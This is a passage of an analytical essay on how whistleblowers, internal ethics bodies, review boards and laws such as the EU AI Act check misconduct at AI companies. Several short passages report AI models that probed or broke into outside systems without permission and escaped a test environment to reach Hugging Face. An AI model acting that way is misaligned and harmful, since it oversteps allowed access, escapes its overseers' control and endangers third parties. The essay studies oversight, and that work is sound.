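Journalists can publish without the company's permission and promise to protect their sources, but they need someone to talk to them or hand over documents. Many disclosures that seem to come from outside therefore start with an employee. Reuters reporters Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham won a Pulitzer Prize for their work on Meta, which included a November 2025 article on fraudulent advertising. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* summarises internal documents in which Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion scam advertisements a day and projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue. Meta's own staff had measured the problem before Reuters made it public.

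Warnings about model testing at OpenAI reached the public in a similar way, after employees had raised them internally. On 29 September 2026 the New York Times reported that executives had dismissed warnings about weak oversight of the tests to keep releases on schedule, according to Lau and colleagues. That month OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, including government websites. It paused the training of its most capable models four days before the article appeared, so the article can't have caused the pause, though the reporters may already have been asking questions.

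Regulators can compel a company to produce documents, and courts can make its executives testify, but they seldom know where to look without a complaint or a news story. Hawley's investigation of Meta began the day after the Reuters report, though the chatbots' behavior with teenagers had been public for months.

### What protection do whistleblowers have?

Employees who use these routes may lose their jobs and a good deal of money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements silenced them. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because those laws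 protect reports of lawbreaking and many of the risks they feared were legal.

Retaliation is hard to prove even where the law forbids it. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections were unrelated. She denies the accusation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that everyone still at the company will take such a dismissal as a warning, whatever the real reason was.

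California has the most specific protection in force in the United States. Its law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the gravest risks. Sayidali and colleagues object that it covers safety warnings only if they concern a possible catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee's disclosure of Meta's chatbot rules would fall far short of that threshold. SB 53 does address escalation directly, by requiring large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report dangers and to share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

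Federal law generally protects private-sector employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most warnings about AI safety aren't about those kinds. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Federal law already uses a similar standard for government employees.

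Sayidali and colleagues apply the proposal to the case of the OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment and reached Hugging Face. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger and told the government. To be protected under Grassley's bill, the employee would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force these disputes into private arbitration.

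In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The bill had not become law by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House-passed version with a Senate committee's version. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections.

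The European Union relies on a general law, a 2019 directive that protects workers who report breaches of EU law in many fields. From August 2026, the AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of the Act itself. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without formally breaking it, which could help an employee who sees a company complying only on paper. An employer that punishes someone who has made a protected report must prove that it had another reason. But the report must relate to an EU rule, so a danger that no EU law addresses may fall outside the directive.

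The directive also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. American whistleblower laws for private companies mostly protect reports made to the government or inside the company. This is a serious gap, because newspapers did more than any internal channel to bring about the changes at Meta and Microsoft.

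### Misconduct that nobody outside hears about

If Bietti's argument is right, misconduct by senior managers should come to light mainly through outsiders. Meta's chatbot rules and Microsoft's work for Unit 8200 both fit this prediction, although what the companies' top executives knew is disputed. But both cases are public scandals, a sample that tends to leave out misconduct caught through internal channels.

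The bias can be very large. Suppose there are 100 cases of serious misconduct. Ethics bodies and other internal channels quietly stop 60 of them, and only three of those ever become known. The other 40 continue, and outsiders expose half. The public then hears of 23 cases, 20 of which (87 per cent) were exposed by outsiders, so internal channels look almost useless even though they stopped most of the misconduct.

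In general, the share of known cases that outsiders exposed is

*e*(1 − *s*) / [*e*(1 − *s*) + *k* × *s*],

where *s* is the share of cases stopped inside, *e* is the chance that outsiders expose a case that continues, and *k* is the chance that a quietly stopped case becomes known. If internal channels stopped only 10 per cent of cases instead of 60, the share would rise from 87 to 99 per cent. A researcher who counted newspaper stories would struggle to tell a good internal system from a very bad one.

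At least one case suggests that companies sometimes refuse requests without announcing it. In the weeks after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli government asked Microsoft for emergency help in rescuing hostages. Microsoft approved some requests and denied others, partly to protect the privacy and other rights of civilians in Gaza, but did not say so publicly until May 2025. It was then defending itself amid controversy, and it did not disclose what it had refused or who had made the decisions. The case also concerns a customer's requests, not misconduct by Microsoft's own executives. Still, without the controversy, the public might never have learned of the refusals.

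The two scandals are better evidence of how internal channels fail than of how often they do. At Meta, the departments that should have caught the problem had approved it. In its first review, Microsoft questioned employees but missed evidence in its own records. Its second inquiry is more encouraging. Once Microsoft had a precise allegation, its lawyers confirmed parts of it from records that no journalist could search, and the company acted within weeks. Internal inquiries may therefore be much better at confirming misconduct than at discovering it, provided that senior managers want an answer.

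A fair test of the prediction would need records of cases that never became scandals. An accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and other companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 may provide some. The accord is voluntary, but it commits the companies to external auditors and an independent committee that will review the auditors' findings. Microsoft could also publish how many reports its new channel receives, how many accuse senior managers, and what the company did about each report accusing a senior manager.

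## When do internal ethics bodies change decisions, and what powers do they need?

Companies rarely announce the products they decided not to sell, but a few have described such decisions to journalists. In September 2020, a financial firm asked Google Cloud about using AI to help decide whom to lend to. Google Cloud expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it, but its ethics committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project, according to Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). The system would have learned from past lending, so the committee expected it to repeat past discrimination. The committee also ruled out all other deals related to creditworthiness until such concerns were resolved.

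This decision is hard to reconcile with the prediction that managers overrule ethics advice when it is expensive. Google gave up a contract and put off a line of business over a request the public knew nothing about. But the committee may have been protecting Google. American law already banned discrimination in lending, and the year before, New York's financial regulator had begun investigating complaints that Apple's credit card gave women lower limits than men. The committee also described its refusal as temporary. The account comes from Tracy Pizzo Frey, a Google manager who sat on two of the company's ethics committees.

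The best argument against Bietti's pessimism is that internal reviewers see a product long before a regulator or journalist does, while it is still easy to change, and can object to harms that no law covers. A fully independent outside body might learn about the same product only after it had hurt someone. On this view, reviewers have to accept some dependence on the company in order to see products early.

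### Microsoft's limits on voices and faces

Microsoft developed software, later sold as Custom Neural Voice, that could imitate a person's voice from a short sample of speech. It could restore the speech of people with impairments, but it could also help someone fake a politician's words. The company's Sensitive Uses panel debated it for more than two years and consulted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, before allowing a full release in February 2021. Customers had to apply for access and keep to approved uses, and technical checks helped ensure that the speaker had taken part in creating the voice. Microsoft (2022) credits its internal review for these limits. The delay and lost customers must have cost the company money, but it gave no figure.

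Few laws dealt with voice cloning at the time, so the review set limits that outside oversight could not yet impose. But those limits applied only to Microsoft. In January 2023 the start-up ElevenLabs opened a voice-cloning tool to the public, and within days people were using it to fake recordings of celebrities saying abusive things.

In June 2022 Microsoft withdrew features of its Azure Face service that were supposed to detect a person's emotions, age, gender and other attributes. New customers lost access immediately and existing customers had a year to stop using them, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. Microsoft said that experts disagree about what "emotions" are, and that the link between facial expressions and feelings varies between regions and groups of people. It also made customers apply for permission to use face recognition.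 Withdrawing features already on sale is better evidence of substance than shelving an unfinished idea.

It is less clear that an ethics body deserves the credit. Microsoft says it was bringing the service into line with its internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, and had consulted researchers inside and outside the company. In VentureBeat's *Microsoft's new moves in responsible AI*, Annette Zimmermann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thought Microsoft acted because it might have no control over how customers used the features. The two explanations are compatible, since uncontrollable misuse is a good ethical reason to withdraw a product. The withdrawal was also narrow. Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* pointed out that it covered only Azure Face, and that Microsoft had merely promised to analyse other emotion-reading systems carefully.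 Microsoft also kept the features for its own accessibility tools, such as Seeing AI, an app for blind people.

Microsoft's announcement of these successes also describes a failure. In March 2020 academics found that speech-to-text software from across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones. Microsoft admitted that its testing before release had not covered enough kinds of speech. Its reviewers had foreseen the easily imagined risk of fraud with synthetic voices, but its testers had missed a difference in error rates that had to be measured.

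More recent examples are smaller. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a review of Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and manages calendars. The agent has to get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original instructions already gave permission. The developers of an image generator made it block more pictures of children, and accepted that it would block some harmless ones too. Both changes make the products slightly less convenient, but customers would probably have wanted them anyway.

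### Executives who say no

The committees that refused business were not independent of management. Google's company-wide panel, which held back new services for reading emotions, consisted of more than a dozen top executives and engineers. IBM's board of about 20 department leaders turned down a client who wanted face recognition adapted to spot fevers and face masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The board decided that manual checks would do the job with less intrusion on privacy. (Bietti credits IBM's later withdrawal from face recognition to political pressure, but this refusal suggests that the board already had doubts about some uses.)

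These bodies could stop a sale because their members had the authority to stop it anyway. That fits Bietti's premise that ethics work needs senior managers' endorsement, but managers sometimes endorse even an expensive refusal. This arrangement is weak because the same executives can change their minds. Axon's outside advisers were more independent. They persuaded the company to keep face recognition off its cameras in 2019, but they couldn't make that decision last.

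Some organisations give a review board formal authority over AI projects. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight described a board that reviewed algorithms. Five of those boards, all in health or finance, could stop a project. The other three, in government, health and a technology company, could only advise.

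One health organisation's board includes at least a regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operations manager. It meets monthly, reviews every algorithm and records the outcomes, and its co-chairs make the decisions. Such reviews can be quick. A finance interviewee said approval could be almost instant for a low-risk model and take two weeks to a month for a complex one. In one health organisation, however, a tool that works with patients' electronic records could need more than a year.

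Ten of the 17 interviewees said that AI governance works best when it builds on existing procedures, and six mentioned support from leaders. Existing procedures may explain why the boards in finance are strong. In 2011, American bank regulators told banks to have people other than the developers check their models, so a bank that reviews an AI system is extending work it already does. A technology company that sets up a review board has no such process to extend, and no bank examiner will ask about the board's work.

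The main obstacle was money, which 13 interviewees raised. Seven said people saw governance as a cost because it slowed development. Two, from finance and health, insisted their organisations would not compromise even when reviews were expensive. Hadley and colleagues chose interviewees likely to be involved in responsible AI and had no data on whether the boards prevented harm. The boards themselves struggled to judge this, and one counted a lack of public failures as success.

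### Where concerns get lost

A board can't stop a harm that nobody reports to it. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who build or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking, a field in which nearly everyone has a moral purpose. Ethical concerns still disappeared at four points. Some people never noticed a problem, while others noticed it but prioritised something else. Others wanted to act but lacked the time, money or authority. Some concerns did shape a design, but nobody then used or maintained it.

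For example, one team was building a tool to screen workers for signs of exploitation. Frontline staff wanted it to collect photographs so they could distinguish people with similar names, but the developers refused because a photograph could put a worker in danger. The developers had the "luxury of time" that a research institute allows. A researcher on another project wanted to spend time with a tool's intended users but had neither the funds nor the mandate, and the prototype remained unfinished. Another interviewee could refuse to share victims' data with the police because their unit's official job was to protect victims.

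Do-Ngoc and Carmel therefore object to describing a single "gap" between principles and practice, because that suggests better training or more principles would close it. Training might help someone notice a problem, but it won't give that person a budget. The study relies on people's accounts of their own work and didn't cover corporate ethics boards. Still, the four points help show what a given reform can fix.

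Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI), tried to help with the first point, noticing a problem. They first spent about 22 hours observing a technology organisation whose governance team had written templates and training and was coaching its data scientists. Most of the data scientists did the minimum. When the researchers asked one about possible concerns, the data scientist replied, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

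The researchers then used a language model to write short, vivid stories about how a person's own project might hurt someone. In one example, software that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance on the accessible lift because few people use it, and a disabled employee is eventually trapped for hours. Twenty-nine practitioners looked for harms in their own projects, first without stories and then with either vivid or plain ones. The average time they spent rose from 5.4 to 16.6 minutes with vivid stories and from 7.5 to 8.3 minutes with plain ones. Participants given vivid stories found about 1.4 new categories of harm on average, compared with 0.3 for those given plain stories.

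The vivid stories had little effect on the few participants who already cared strongly about the subject, which is good news for an ethics team because those people need the least persuading. But everyone did the task without stories first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the second task. Participants may also have spent some of the extra minutes reading more absorbing stories. Only nine people answered a survey two months later. Several who had seen the vivid stories reported changes to their work, which is encouraging but too little evidence to show a lasting effect. The experiment also did not cover the stage at which most ethics workers say they lose, when fixing the harm would delay a launch.

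A company's culture may help at that stage. Maile, Brooks and colleagues (2025), in *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work*, interviewed 30 employees of five British technology businesses, who said that company values guide their conduct when colleagues and leaders act on them. The findings may be favourable partly because the companies had agreed to take part and employees were judging their own workplaces. Culture also depends on leaders, and a written power can remain in force after they leave.

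### Six powers and how managers can evade them

In the earlier example, a company corrected only 15 of 100 harmful products because its rates of referral, detection and acceptance were 50, 60 and 50 per cent. Raising one of these rates to 90 per cent would increase the number corrected to 27 at most, while raising all three would increase it to 73. A company can therefore announce an impressive reform that achieves little if it grants one power and withholds the others.

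**Compulsory referral** stops product teams from choosing whether to face a review. Microsoft's developers must notify its Office of Responsible AI of every sensitive use, according to the company's OECD submission. But a team can describe its product as if the rule did not apply, as the manager of the call-centre tool did by writing that it "supports staff retention". It can also add a risky feature in steps too small to trigger a review. Reviewers could catch some of this by inspecting a random sample of unreferred projects. Referring every product would be a mistake without enough reviewers, because hurried reviews of them all could be worse than careful reviews of the riskiest tenth.

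Access to documents and staff makes reviewers less dependent on the product team's own account. Managers can undermine this access by sending thousands of pages just before a launch, discussing anything awkward by phone, or involving lawyers and claiming legal privilege. One of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed complained that audit paperwork is useless once privilege keeps it hidden. The right to test a product is harder to obstruct, because a test produces evidence that the product team didn't write. But testing requires computing power and skilled staff, so a company can weaken this right by cutting the budget.

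A veto would have settled the dispute over the call-centre tool in the reviewers' favour. But managers can get round a veto by calling a release a "pilot" or a "preview", or by appointing reviewers who will never use it. Reviewers may also hesitate to use such a drastic power against colleagues. A power to delay might work better. If reviewers could hold back a product for 60 days unless the directors decided otherwise, an executive who wanted to launch sooner would have to explain the dispute to the directors, a task that normally falls to the reviewers. A 60-day delay can be expensive in a competitive market, so this power would give reviewers something to bargain with, but companies also have a reason to refuse it.

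**A protected budget and fixed terms** make it safer to object, as the earlier example of a team that risked closure shows. A company can still freeze the budget while the number of products grows, leave computing power out of it, or wait for a troublesome member's term to end. Past success doesn't protect a team either. Jen Gennai, who founded Google's Responsible Innovation team, explained the company's decision on emotion-reading services to Reuters in 2021, and less than three years later Google split the team up. Job security also protects reviewers who are idle or mistaken, so directors should be able to dismiss them, but only for stated reasons.

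**The right to publish** raises the chance that outsiders will learn about ignored advice. But managers will tell the ethics body less if it can repeat what they say. They may also label everything confidential, or delay each report with trade-secret checks until it is out of date. A narrower right would avoid much of this. The body could publish how many products it reviewed, changed, delayed and stopped each year, and the company's reasons for rejecting its advice. Microsoft says it has declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. It could start by publishing a yearly count of these refusals.

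Counts of requested changes can also mislead, because some of the changes may be trivial. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, mentions in his slides an internal study of Copilot, the company's coding tool, that led to more than 30 requests and to new safety features. A reader would need to know which requests the developers refused.

**Reporting to directors** lets reviewers bypass an executive who is part of the problem. Managers can understate a problem to directors, as they did at Wells Fargo, so reviewers need to write their own reports and meet the directors without executives present. This power achieves little if one person controls the board, and it can be slow unless reviewers also have a right to call an urgent meeting.

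An ethics body reviewing ordinary products most needs powers of referral, testing and delay, because disputes are frequent and usually concern facts about the product. When the problem is misconduct by senior managers, reporting to directors and some right to publish matter more, because those managers can block the body's other powers.

### Three stronger designs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each created a body with more formal power than an ordinary ethics committee. The three bodies differ in what they control.

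OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left the committee that September, and OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were addressed. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as profit. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object, on terms that let the committee require safety measures, including halting a release permitted under OpenAI's risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is a member of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board but only an observer on the company's board.

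Soon afterwards Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell a committee that had no need to act from one that was unwilling to. The power to halt a release also doesn't prevent harm during testing, as became clear in the summer of 2026. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so halting their release would have come too late.

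Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, elect some of the company's directors, and the design allows that share to grow to a majority. The trust can't stop a product itself, but a majority of directors can overrule or replace the chief executive. The trustees chose Jay Kreps, a software executive, as a director in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. These appointments show that the trust has used its power, but not whether its directors would block a profitable model. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

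Meta's Oversight Board has the clearest public record of overruling the company it oversees. In June 2023 it ordered Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video, as it was required to, but refused to suspend the accounts. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised it for acting hastily. The board can correct individual decisions but can't stop Meta from changing the policy behind them.

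| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic chose the first trustees, who choose their successors | Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped to choose the other members |
| Where the money comes from | OpenAI and its foundation, whose wealth is mainly its stake in OpenAI | Anthropic set up the trust; trustees have no financial stake in the company | A trust that Meta funded with $130 million in 2019 and a further $150 million in 2022 |
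| What it can compel | Safety measures, including a halt to a release | The election of some directors, rising to a majority | The removal or restoration of particular content |
| Known use of its power | No public record of a halted release as of late 2025 | Elected directors in 2024 and 2025 | Has overruled Meta many times |

At the call-centre company, a committee like OpenAI's could stop the sale of forecasts about named workers. A trust like Anthropic's could do nothing about that sale, but over several years it could elect directors who would take such disputes more seriously. A board like Meta's could help one worker who complained about a forecast, while the company went on making forecasts about everyone else.

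Money remains a weak point in all three. Meta can't take back the money it has put into the Oversight Board's trust, but the trust will eventually need more. The OpenAI Foundation owned about a quarter of OpenAI after the restructuring, so halting an important release could reduce the foundation's own wealth. Anthropic's trustees don't have that conflict, but shareholders who do could rewrite the trustees' powers.

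### Can law supply the missing force?

OpenAI can't quietly abolish its committee, because it has made commitments about the committee to a public official. Legislation could give reviewers similar support at every company. Bill Foster, an American congressman, told Reuters that when he asks companies to sacrifice profit, he hears, "What about our shareholders and our competitors?" Legislation would also answer that objection, because the competitors would have the same legal duty.

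The EU's AI Act is the most important example. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, managing workers and judging whether someone can repay a loan. A company that sells such a system will have to manage its risks, check its training data for bias, and keep technical documentation and automatic logs. It will also have to make human oversight possible and monitor the system after sale. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

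The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Most systems already on sale before these dates will be exempt until the company significantly changes their design. A company therefore has an incentive to launch early, and until the duties apply, its ethics staff can cite only a future penalty.

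The Act provides some of the six powers better than others. Its definitions of high-risk uses work like compulsory referral, and public authorities can demand documents and order a company to withdraw a dangerous product. But the Act doesn't require a company to have an ethics body, or protect the budget or tenure of an existing one. For most high-risk uses, the company checks its own compliance, so the law still relies heavily on the people whose independence is in doubt.

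Legal duties may also produce little more than paperwork, as Edelman and Waldman found with laws on discrimination and privacy. *Engaged AI Governance* offers an early look at how this could happen under the AI Act. In November 2025 the study's first author, who was also the AI governance officer of a small start-up, held a 90-minute workshop with eight of the company's engineers and product staff. They placed 14 requirements drawn from the Act on a chart of effort and impact.

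The staff welcomed requirements that helped users or made their own work easier, such as automatic logs for tracing errors. They put technical documentation and formal risk management in the chart's "Money Pit" section, for high-effort tasks that achieve little. The researchers concluded that staff take a rule seriously when they can see whom it helps, but treat it superficially when it seems to exist for auditors.

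The workshop changed some attitudes. One participant came to see governance "less like a necessary evil". But seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance competed with product quality for time and money. This was a single session at one company whose products were not high-risk, and the colleague who ran it had an obvious interest in the subject. It can't show how a large company would behave when facing a fine.

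The staff's dislike of documentation is also a poor argument against requiring it. An outside inspector can't check a system without records, and developers value records less than the inspector does. But an inspector may accept a complete file as proof that a product is safe. Regulators can reduce that risk by testing some products themselves, much as the separate agency in Gujarat measured pollution again after the auditors had finished.

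Law helps reviewers most when it bans something outright. In 2022, Microsoft's staff had to argue that reading emotions from faces was unreliable and open to misuse. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited most systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, so a reviewer who finds such a feature in a product for European offices can cite the ban instead.

The call-centre tool would probably be high-risk under the Act, because it profiles workers and could affect their promotion or dismissal. Once the duties apply, the company would have to look for and address the bias against women returning from parental leave, whatever its executives thought of the ethics team. But the Act wouldn't forbid forecasts about named workers. Unless data protection or employment law did, the executives who wanted the sale would still decide whether to allow them.
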